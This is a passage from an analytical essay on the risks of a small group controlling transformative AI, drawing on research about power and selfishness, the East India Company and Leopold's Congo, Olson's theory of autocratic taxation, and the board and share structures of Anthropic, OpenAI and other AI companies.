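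Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty made fewer self-serving choices at first, but power made them more self-serving too. This effect was larger in leaders with more testosterone.

Part of the effect may have come from how the experiments defined power. When a leader took an extra 50 points from one follower, that follower lost 60, but with three followers each lost only 20, which may be easier to excuse. The fourth option also tripled what the leader could gain. So some leaders may have responded to the larger reward or the more thinly spread harm rather than to power itself. Both conditions would be extreme for the ten, who could take $8 billion from the world at a cost of about a dollar a person. But the students could take only money, so the experiments show that power can make people more selfish, not whether they would come to prefer command, fame or rockets.

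Character may matter more than this suggests. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, which is roughly how central being a good person is to someone's view of themselves. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior among people with a strong one. DeCelles and colleagues tested the explanation that feeling powerful made the second group more alert to moral questions and the first group less so. If they are right, it matters a great deal who the ten are. If the Swiss experiments are a better guide, good people would start from a better position but power would still change them.

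There are reasons to trust the Swiss experiments more. DeCelles and colleagues studied the feeling of power, and much research of this kind only asks people to remember or imagine having it. Bendahan and colleagues object that imagining power is different from having it, and that participants may guess what the researcher expects. Attempts to repeat such studies have sometimes failed even to make people feel powerful. The wider technique of using a slight cue to change how people think or act has a poor record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close repeats of earlier experiments. Of the 18 that involved an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 run by independent teams did, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Those experiments covered many subjects besides power, so they don't refute DeCelles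 and colleagues, whose survey did not rest on a laboratory cue. But it is hard to tell from a survey of working adults whether power changes people or whether certain kinds of people are more likely to get it.

### Is profit the safer motive?

If power tends to make people more selfish, it may be better for them to want money than something else. The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of this idea in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). European writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had watched princes ruin countries for glory. They looked for a milder passion that could restrain the dangerous ones, and many settled on the love of gain. They argued that a man who wants money is predictable and has to stay on good terms with his trading partners. Montesquieu added that merchants could use bills of exchange to move their wealth abroad. Kings therefore had a reason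 to behave moderately, since seizing property would drive it out of the country.

John Maynard Keynes made the same point in his *General Theory* (1936), writing that it is better for a man to "tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow-citizens". He knew that money can be a means to power over others, but thought it was sometimes an alternative. On this view, the end of the profit motive at Firm A would be bad news, because ambitious people who now compete to be the richest might compete to command the most people instead.

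Many critics of AI companies think nearly the opposite. In his suit, Musk treated OpenAI's adoption of a profit motive as the betrayal, and some of the employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would rush releases for profit. This is a serious worry while companies are racing close rivals.

Both views describe profit in a world where people can refuse to trade. Montesquieu's merchants restrained kings because they could move their wealth out of reach, and customers restrained merchants because they could buy elsewhere. If Firm A had total control, its customers would have no other seller and nobody could move their wealth out of its reach. Executives who loved money could take it instead of trading for it. The restraint came mostly from the need to trade, so the love of money alone would not preserve it. The race that worries the critics would also end, because Firm A would have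 no rivals.

C. S. Lewis argued in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949) that it might be better to live under robber barons than under moral busybodies, because a greedy man sometimes has enough, while someone who torments people for their own good does so with a clear conscience. But if AI did all the work, most people would have no wages and nothing that Firm A needed, so a firm that cared only about profit would have no reason to feed them. Hadshar raised this danger in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that rich countries already let people in poor countries starve, although preventing it would cost them relatively little. Executives with a mission might still feed people who had nothing to offer the firm.

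Hirschman also noted that Adam Ferguson and Alexis de Tocqueville doubted the calming effect of money. They feared that people absorbed in their private affairs would let a despot rule as long as he kept order. In a similar scenario of Hadshar's, elections continue, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. They are content because they are getting richer, while a small group decides foreign policy and shapes what people believe.

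### Control by people with a mission

Someone who thinks one group will inevitably control transformative AI has good reason to prefer people who sincerely want to benefit humanity. With no rivals, they could test a dangerous model for years before using it. They could refuse to sell weapons, develop medicines for patients who cannot pay, and stop anyone else from using AI to design a plague. Competing companies might want to do all this but be unable to afford it. Elected governments have started disastrous wars, and they often neglect foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. A careful group could protect these people too, and could hand over power once the most dangerous period had passed. If DeCelles and colleagues are right, power might make such a group more conscientious.

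Every contender can claim that only it can be trusted with control of transformative AI. Musk wanted control partly because he feared Hassabis, and Brockman and Sutskever then feared Musk. If each group believes its own claim, good intentions give all of them a reason to race.

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Altman gave a related warning that a handful of companies or people could control AI and everyone else would lose their say. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reports his view that fear of AI could itself bring this about, because people who "feel a need to protect the world" may be willing to give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley reads this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei. Altman has an interest in the matter, since he runs one of the few companies that could gain such control and was arguing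 against stricter regulation. The regulation Amodei supports would also give the state more say over Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to rule alone. Still, the danger Altman described is real and applies to his company as much as to Anthropic.

If a single group makes every decision, nobody else can stop its mistakes, even if it means well. Suppose a careful group has a 1% chance each year of making an irreversible mistake. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If an independent body could stop nine out of ten of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 5%. Such a body would sometimes block good decisions as well. But without it, the group would have to notice every serious error itself, and people who rose through the same company are likely to have the same blind spots.

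The original ten might not stay in charge, either. They could die, fall out or give in to threats, and ten people are easier to threaten than a legislature. Whoever replaced them would inherit AI systems that obeyed without question, and could abandon the original mission and use that power for something else.

Hadshar thinks that even if none of this went wrong and the ten kept everybody fed, housed and healthy, the future would still be "a lot less good than it could have been" with proper representation and good ways of deciding things together. Ten people cannot know what billions of others want, and their guesses would reflect their own backgrounds. A defender of the ten could reply that AI systems might interview everyone on Earth, but the ten would still decide which answers to act on.

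The case for a mission-led group is therefore much better if someone else can stop it. Executives who care more about the mission than about being in charge should want this too, because they might be wrong or their successors might be worse. They would have to arrange it early, since a promise to accept oversight is worth little once nobody can enforce it. Brockman and Sutskever gave much the same advice in 2017, when they asked for a structure in which nobody would have absolute control, rather than proposing a more trustworthy person to hold it.

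## What happened when trading companies became governments

A few companies and at least one king have ruled people who had almost no way to refuse them. The English East India Company governed Bengal and later most of India. Leopold II of Belgium ran the Congo Free State as a private possession. Their histories help show whether people keep seeking profit once they can take what they want by force, and what eventually stops them.

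### The East India Company takes over Bengal's taxes

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. For a century and a half it was mainly a trader, and it paid for Bengal's cloth largely with silver from Europe. Its army defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757 and a coalition that included the Mughal emperor in 1764. In 1765 the emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and the Company could then use taxes from Bengal to buy cloth there.

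Adam Smith, in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), gives figures for the years just after the change:

| Around 1768 | Pounds a year |
|---|---|
| Income: net tax revenue from the new territory | 2,049,000 |
| Income: customs and other land revenue | 439,000 |
| Income: profit from trade, on the lowest account | 400,000 |
| Payment: dividends to shareholders, at 10% | 320,000 |
| Payment: to the British government | 400,000 |

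The directors still wanted profit, but they now got more of it from taxes, which brought in about five times as much as trade. Shareholders gained compared with their earlier dividend of about 6%, or £192,000 a year, but the British government gained more. In 1767 it claimed that the territory belonged to the Crown and settled for £400,000 a year, while Parliament limited the dividend so that the Company would pay off its debts of £6 million or £7 million. The first outside check on the Company therefore protected the Treasury and the Company's creditors but did nothing for Bengal.

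On these figures, the Company had more than £2 million a year left after paying shareholders and the government, enough to clear its debts within a few years. Instead, its debts grew, partly because of war and partly because its employees in India took so much for themselves.

The Company called these employees its servants. It paid them little, and they traded on their own account. They used Company permits to move their private cargoes duty-free, while local merchants could owe up to 40%. When Bengal's ruler, Mir Qasim, tried to end this advantage in 1763, the Company went to war and replaced him. A House of Commons committee later counted more than £2 million in gifts that Company men had taken in Bengal between 1757 and 1766, about as much as shareholders received in seven years of 10% dividends. The directors sent orders forbidding these practices, but a letter took about six months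 to arrive.

Some owners also wanted something other than dividends. Smith writes that men bought shares for the vote, which gave them a say in "the appointment of the plunderers of India". A man who could place his friends in Bengal for a few years often cared little about the value of his stock. These private benefits of control diverted money from the Company's profit.

### Famine and bankruptcy

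The rains failed in 1769, and the famine that followed killed between one and ten million people in a region of about 30 million. The Company spent roughly £15,000 on importing grain, less than 1% of a year's net tax revenue. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Even so, the net collections of 1771 exceeded those of 1768, because the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". In London, the dividend was still rising towards 12.5%, the limit Parliament had agreed. No outside check protected the people of Bengal, who had no vote, no shares and no other government to turn to.

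When a banking crisis spread through London in 1772, the Company already owed money to the Bank of England, the customs house and the Treasury. It had also agreed to pay more than £1.2 million in bills from India. Its employees often used such bills to send their fortunes home, paying money into the Company's treasury in Calcutta and collecting it in London. To avoid bankruptcy, the Company cut its dividend to 6% and asked the government to waive its annual payment of £400,000 and lend it £1.4 million.

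Parliament lent the money and set conditions. The act of 1773 created a governor-general and a council of four, whom Parliament chose, and a new royal court in Calcutta. It barred the most senior officials from private trade and from accepting gifts. Under the new terms the Treasury would eventually take three-quarters of any surplus above an 8% dividend, but Smith thought that people who had managed their own money badly would manage other people's no better. He reported in 1784 that the Company was in greater distress than ever and was again asking for help.

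### From merchant to salaried ruler

The act of 1784 set up a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the Company's wars, taxes and government. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. In 1813, about fifty years after the conquest, Parliament ended the monopoly of trade with India, and rivals finally became a check on the Company. It kept its monopoly only on tea and trade with China. Merchants shut out by the monopoly had lobbied hard for the change, and they and Britain's cotton mills gained most from it.

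The act of 1833 ended the Company's remaining trade. The Company went on governing India, and its shareholders received a fixed 10.5% on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, out of Indian taxes. They received the same amount whether India's revenue rose or fell.

The Company therefore governed for another quarter of a century with no trade and no prospect of a higher dividend. Even so, it kept its opium monopoly, collected heavy land taxes, and annexed Sindh, Punjab and Awadh. Its officials still had careers to make, and they needed revenue to pay for an expensive army. This may be the closest historical example of a company that kept power after its owners had lost any reason to seek more profit. The example is imperfect because ministers in London could overrule the directors throughout.

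### Leopold's Congo

Leopold had far fewer people to answer to. European powers recognised his claim to the Congo in 1884 and 1885, and the Belgian parliament let him head a second state on condition that it and Belgium shared only a ruler. The Congo had no parliament. Leopold claimed the land outside the villages, along with its ivory and rubber, and gave large areas to companies in which his state usually held shares. One of them, Abir, could tax the inhabitants and took the tax in rubber. Armed guards held hostages and killed or mutilated people who brought in too little. Estimates of the fall in population during Leopold's rule range from 1.2 million to 10 million.

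According to Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), the rubber company Abir spent 1.35 francs to gather a kilogram of rubber and ship it to Antwerp, where it sold for as much as 10 francs. So Leopold still ran the Congo for profit, though almost nobody there could refuse him. He had no use for so much rubber himself, but he wanted monuments and greenhouses in Belgium and villas on the French Riviera, and in both places he had to pay builders and landowners like anyone else. Even his hold on the Congo depended on rifles, steamers and officers from Europe.

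Selling rubber abroad also exposed Leopold. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a British shipping line, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the people who gathered the rubber, and helped start an international campaign. Belgium annexed the Congo in 1908, after 23 years of Leopold's rule. It took over the colony's debts and promised him 50 million francs in gratitude for his sacrifices.

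### Smith on the merchant who governs

Smith explains in Book IV why the Company treated Bengal worse than a ruler who lives on taxes might be expected to treat his subjects. As the sovereign of Bengal, the Company should have wanted Indian goods to sell for as much as possible and European goods to be cheap there, because both would make its subjects richer and able to pay more tax. It should also have welcomed every rival buyer. But as a merchant it wanted to buy Indian goods cheaply, sell European goods at high prices and keep rivals out.

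Suppose the Company taxes a third of Bengal's income and forces weavers to accept £300 less for their cloth. It gains £300 as a merchant and loses £100 in tax as a sovereign, a net gain of £200. But if the low price drives weavers out of business and Bengal's income is £900 lower every year afterwards, the Company loses £300 in tax each year. The first year's loss alone exceeds the £200 gain, so the Company would have done better to pay the full price.

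Smith still expected the Company to prefer "the little and transitory profit of the monopolist" to a larger and more permanent revenue, because its directors were used to thinking of trade as their real business and of government as a way to buy more cheaply. He had heard that Dutch traders burned spices in good years to keep prices up, and that English officials in Bengal made peasants plough up poppies or rice, depending on which crop the official wanted to sell.

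The servants had even less reason to restrain themselves. Their employers owned the country and at least had a long-term interest in it, whereas each servant hoped to make a fortune and leave. Smith wrote that once a servant was home, he would not care if an earthquake swallowed the whole country. Smith blamed the servants' situation, not their characters, and thought their critics would probably have behaved no better.

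Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the “Wretched Spirit of Monopoly” in the East Indies*, argues that Smith's calls to abolish the monopoly and to reform the Company's government were inseparable. Parliament eventually did much of this, but separating the Company's roles as trader and ruler was not enough to protect taxpayers. In 1832 and 1833, almost twenty years after the monopoly in India ended, heavy taxes worsened a famine in Guntur that killed 150,000 people, a third of the population. The Company later reported that the district's troubles had cost it more than £2.5 million in revenue.

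Firm A would face the same conflict if it sold AI to people it also taxed. As a seller it would want to charge a high price, but as their ruler it would want AI to be cheap so that they produced more for it to tax.

### Why a secure ruler leaves people something

The economist Mancur Olson turned the sovereign's side of Smith's argument into a general theory. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his subjects heavily but drove out other bandits. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to roving bandits. Roving bandits take everything, so people produce little. A "stationary bandit" who stays and keeps others away earns more by taking only part of what people produce, because they then have a reason to work.

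If the ruler takes a share *t* of output *Y*(*t*), his revenue is

*R* = *t* × *Y*(*t*)

Output falls as *t* rises. Suppose people would produce $100 billion a year if he took nothing, and $1 billion less for each percentage point that he takes:

| Ruler's share | Output | Ruler's revenue | Left for the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $75 billion | $18.75 billion | $56.25 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
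| 75% | $25 billion | $18.75 billion | $6.25 billion |
| 100% | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A purely selfish ruler stops raising his share of output at 50%. *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy* (Azfar and McGuire, 2001) gives the general condition as *t* × *Y*′(*t*) + *Y*(*t*) = 0, where *t* is the ruler's share, *Y*(*t*) is output, and *Y*′(*t*) is the rate at which output changes as his share rises. At that point, the ruler's gain from taking a slightly larger share equals his loss from lower output.

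He will also pay for some roads and courts, but too few. He gets half of any increase in output, so he will build a canal only if it adds at least $2 for every $1 it costs him. If a canal costs $10 billion and adds $15 billion, he would receive only $7.5 billion, so he won't build it, although the country as a whole would gain $5 billion.

Rulers who earn income in the economy themselves take less in tax. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves this for democratic majorities. In the example above, a ruling group that earned half of all income would choose to take nothing for itself, because the tax would reduce its own earnings by more than it collected from everyone else.

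This depends on the ruler expecting to stay. Suppose a mill is worth $100 million and pays him $10 million a year in tax. If he expects to rule for thirty years, taxing it brings in $300 million, ignoring interest. If he expects to last only five, taxing it brings in $50 million, so he does better to seize it. The Company's servants, who meant to leave Bengal as soon as they were rich, behaved much like roving bandits, although the government they worked for was stationary. Olson adds that no court can enforce an absolute ruler's promise not to seize property, so people invest less even when he means it. The Company tried to reassure Bengal's landlords in 1793 by fixing their land tax permanently.

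Leaving an elected government in place might not help people much. In Azfar and McGuire's model, a democratic government that shares a territory with such a ruler does best by doing nothing. If it adds a 10% tax to the ruler's 50% in the example, output falls from $50 billion to $40 billion. The new tax raises $4 billion, but people's after-tax income drops from $25 billion to $16 billion. The ruler has already paid for every project that returns at least $2 for each $1, so spending the government's $4 billion could add at most about $8 billion to output, and people would keep only $3.2 billion of that.

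### When AI produces the output

Olson's ruler restrains himself because people stop working if he takes too much. Firm A's AI systems would produce just as much if it took everything they produced. Suppose the AI systems produce $1,000 billion a year and people can still produce up to $100 billion. Firm A takes all $1,000 billion from the AI systems, plus at most $25 billion from people. It still has a reason not to tax people at 100%, but they now supply only about 2% of its income.

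Suppose also that AI systems could produce another $40 billion with the land and electricity that people use. Firm A would then gain $15 billion a year by taking both and letting people's output fall to nothing, which would have ruined a ruler who depended on human work.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this reasoning to governments and companies in general. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisation's power. AI that replaces human labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second. They compare this to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil does not need educated taxpayers, only enough workers, roads and ports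 to get the oil out.

Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and they need people to work as soldiers and officials. AI would keep improving and could do those jobs as well. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to supply a share as large as oil does there, governments would have much less reason to care about everyone else's earnings.

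### Objections to the oil comparison

Oil has not ruined every country that has it. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Norway has saved more than $300,000 per citizen. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship.

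Drago and Laine accept the exceptions but doubt they would help. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in autocracies such as Oman to rulers' fear of revolt, and a ruler with AI surveillance and drones would have less to fear. These are good answers for Firm A, which by assumption nobody could vote out or overthrow, but weaker ones for a present-day democracy, which would have time to write tax laws while people still had power.

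Generosity might also become very cheap. Giving eight billion people $5,000 a year each would cost $40 trillion, about a third of today's world output. If AI made output ten times as large, the same payments would cost about 3% of it. Executives who cared even slightly about other people might pay that. But Olson points out that autocrats' most expensive tastes are for military power, prestige and more territory, which have no obvious limit. Drago and Laine would not want to rely on an arrangement that people had no power to defend.

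The oil comparison also assumes that a few owners keep the income, but competition between similar AI companies could pass most of it to customers. Drago and Laine expect several powerful AI developers, so their argument does not depend on one firm winning.

The main difference between an oil ruler and an AI owner, as far as profit is concerned, is that the ruler has to sell his oil. Oil doesn't directly provide food or weapons, so he needs foreign customers and their money, as Leopold did. AI can directly make most of what its owner wants, apart from a few goods that stay scarce. The resource curse could therefore continue even after the owner stopped seeking profit. Firm A might neglect people because they were useless to its space programme, without caring whether the programme or the neglect made money.

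### Soldiers, clerks and consent from home

The Company and Leopold depended on people in ways that a firm with total control would not. Most of the Company's soldiers were Indian. When much of its Bengal army mutinied in 1857, the Company lost control of a large part of northern India, and Parliament took over the Company's government the following year. Leopold's army also mutinied more than once. AI workers that cannot refuse orders would not mutiny.

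The Company's clerks also limited it by taking much of the money before it reached London. Obedient AI systems would pass all of it to the firm's leaders, and none would go to the newspapers, as Morel did after comparing the cargoes.

Both rulers also needed permission from governments at home. The Company's charter came up for renewal about every twenty years, and in 1813 and 1833 Parliament renewed it on worse terms. Leopold needed Belgium's consent to hold a second crown, and he borrowed from the Belgian state to keep running the Congo. But these governments took decades to act, and did so mostly when the rulers needed money or the scandal became too embarrassing. A firm with total control would have no charter to renew and would not need a loan like the one that gave Parliament the chance to intervene in 1773.

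## Who can overrule the executives: boards, trusts and share classes

Parliament could change the East India Company's charter each time it came up for renewal, but an AI company's charter has no renewal date. The company files it with a state, often Delaware, and its directors and shareholders can normally amend it themselves. The charter and the surrounding law determine who elects the directors, who can hire and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors. Firm A's ten executives hold most of the votes, so they would choose their own supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI have given someone else much of the power to choose directors.

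### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Both companies are public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have to run it for its own shareholders. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, that Meta's directors should also consider the harm the company did to other companies its shareholders invest in. Directors of a public benefit corporation have to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

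The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation could matter when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public's interests as well as the price.

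Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake would then cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply if the company were listed, and most investment funds could meet it. Members of the public cannot sue on this ground, even if the company's AI has harmed them. Enforcement of the public purpose therefore depends on investors, most of whom bought their shares to make money.

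An investor who sued would probably lose. The law protects directors' decisions about how to balance profit against other interests if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest, and choose something that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Suppose that delaying a model for six months would cost a company $10 billion and halve a small risk of disaster. A sensible person could approve either delaying the model or releasing it on time, so either would be lawful. Courts have rarely applied this test. Few listed companies are public benefit corporations, and the examples ABC News gives, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

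The legal form of a public benefit corporation protects directors who give up profit for the public, but does little to make them do so. Unless the charter sets stricter terms, the board and a majority of the votes can also turn the corporation back into an ordinary company. Whether the public purpose restrains the executives therefore depends mostly on who holds the votes and chooses the board.

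### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic separates votes from claims on profit almost completely:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
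| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and one empty seat. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trustees elect their own successors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good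 corporate governance rather than AI safety.

Anthropic's trust picks four of the company's seven directors. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, but otherwise must act through the directors they choose.

The founders' voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each therefore owns roughly 1.4%, and the seven together about 10%. If they all kept their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they would own about 2% and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Firm A's ten executives are in much the same position, except that no trust elects most of their board.

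The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders could decide the outcome. The share disappears if the number of founders in their joint company stays below three for 90 days. If four of the seven founders left, the share would remain, and any two of the other three could direct 50.1% of the vote.

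Founder control will therefore end, though perhaps not for decades. The trust's share does not expire, so after the founders are gone the trust will have the largest say in who runs the company. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, which makes replacing them slow. Companies once used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers.

### Whether the trust could dismiss Anthropic's chief executive

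The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, but the directors it elects could do so if all four of their seats were filled and all four agreed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, described the board in early October, before the share sale. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it had not, two of them Amodei and his sister Daniela. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would have had one in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied vote would not have removed him anyway.

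Mowshowitz concludes from the full filing that Anthropic's founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Popular AI describes as covering a specified set of protections. The founders' 50.1% is therefore not enough by itself, so the employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the trust.

Before Anthropic went public, a large enough majority of its stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried and Reiter (2026) call this a "kill switch" in their summary of *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The paper studies companies that raise money from people who want profit and then let self-appointed guardians decide how much of it to give up. loops found no kill switch in Anthropic's charter and inferred that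 it must be in the trust's own agreement, which the company had not published.

The likely reasons for switching off the trust depend on who can do it. Investors would be most likely to do it if the trustees gave up too much profit. Founders and employees also own stock, so they might act for the same reason, but they might also act because the trustees had tried to restrain the founders. That second motive could make the trust weakest in a dispute with the founders, when it would be most needed.

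Stokel-Walker could not find a clear rule in the prospectus about who has the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The directors can overrule management on a release, as on almost anything else, but they have to know about the problem and be willing to act.

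### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26% of the business, but its control comes from a special class of stock that gives its board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. OpenAI described this arrangement in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in which the state agreed not to object to the restructuring. The foundation must also consent before the company can change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that vote on directors.

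Under the agreement, the foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that in ordinary cases, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. If Kolter's committee disagrees, it has to intervene.

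The directors of OpenAI's company also have a stricter duty than those of most public benefit corporations. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. If a safety delay would cost $10 billion, for example, they are supposed to ignore that cost. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised the restructuring, considers this the most important of the twenty concessions that California and Delaware obtained.

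The money could still influence the decision indirectly. A director might argue that OpenAI must earn the $10 billion to stay ahead of less careful companies, and that falling behind would harm humanity. He would then be justifying profit by the mission, and it would be hard to prove in court that he was insincere. The directors might also disagree about whether a decision concerned safety.

The foundation also has its own financial interest. If a release added $100 billion to OpenAI's value, the foundation's stake would rise by $26 billion, which it could spend on medical research or other good causes. Anthropic's trust would gain nothing from a similar release by Anthropic. Most of the foundation's directors have also served on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement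 required that, within a year, a second director join Kolter in serving only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who may observe the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

OpenAI has an outside overseer that Anthropic does not, California's attorney general. Under their agreement, OpenAI's foundation must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. That gives him time to examine the change and go to court, though he cannot veto it. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Jesse Fried nonetheless told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

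### How other AI companies compare

Google, Meta and xAI have no trust or foundation above their boards. Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull. SpaceX, which now owns xAI according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, has a share structure that gives Elon Musk extra votes.

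| Company | Who appoints the directors? | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who can stop a release? | Who can change the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust appoints most of them, and the founders normally decide the rest | The board, most of whose members the trust elects | Management or the board; no outside body has a special power | Several groups have to agree; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
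| OpenAI | The foundation | The company's board, whose members the foundation can replace | Altman, the board or the foundation's safety committee | The company, with the foundation's consent to major changes and notice to California |
| Google (Alphabet) | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding about half of the votes | The board | Management or the board | The board and shareholders |
| Meta | Shareholders, in practice Zuckerberg | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace its members | Zuckerberg or the board | The board and Zuckerberg |
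| xAI (SpaceX) | Shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | The board, subject to Musk's votes | Musk or the board | The board and shareholders, again with extra votes for Musk |

Meta is closest to Firm A, because its chief executive can replace the directors who supervise him. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have similar power if they vote together, but the chief executive is Sundar Pichai. If Pichai started spending Google's profit on a private project, Page and Brin would have the votes to stop him and a large financial reason to do so.

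On paper, OpenAI gives outsiders the most power over its executives. Its earlier nonprofit board had even more freedom from investors, but the board's first attempt to use that freedom against the chief executive failed.

### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fully controlled the for-profit business. It chose its own members and answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no vote on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

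Employees could press the board to reinstate Altman without challenging its legal right to dismiss him. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, also signed. Many employees had a financial reason too, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

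Altman returned after four days. If the employees had left, the directors would have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it, while Microsoft would have had the staff, the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. That was a defensible reading of a mission to benefit humanity, but if the same people then built the same technology at Microsoft, the directors would have given up their influence over it without making anyone safer.

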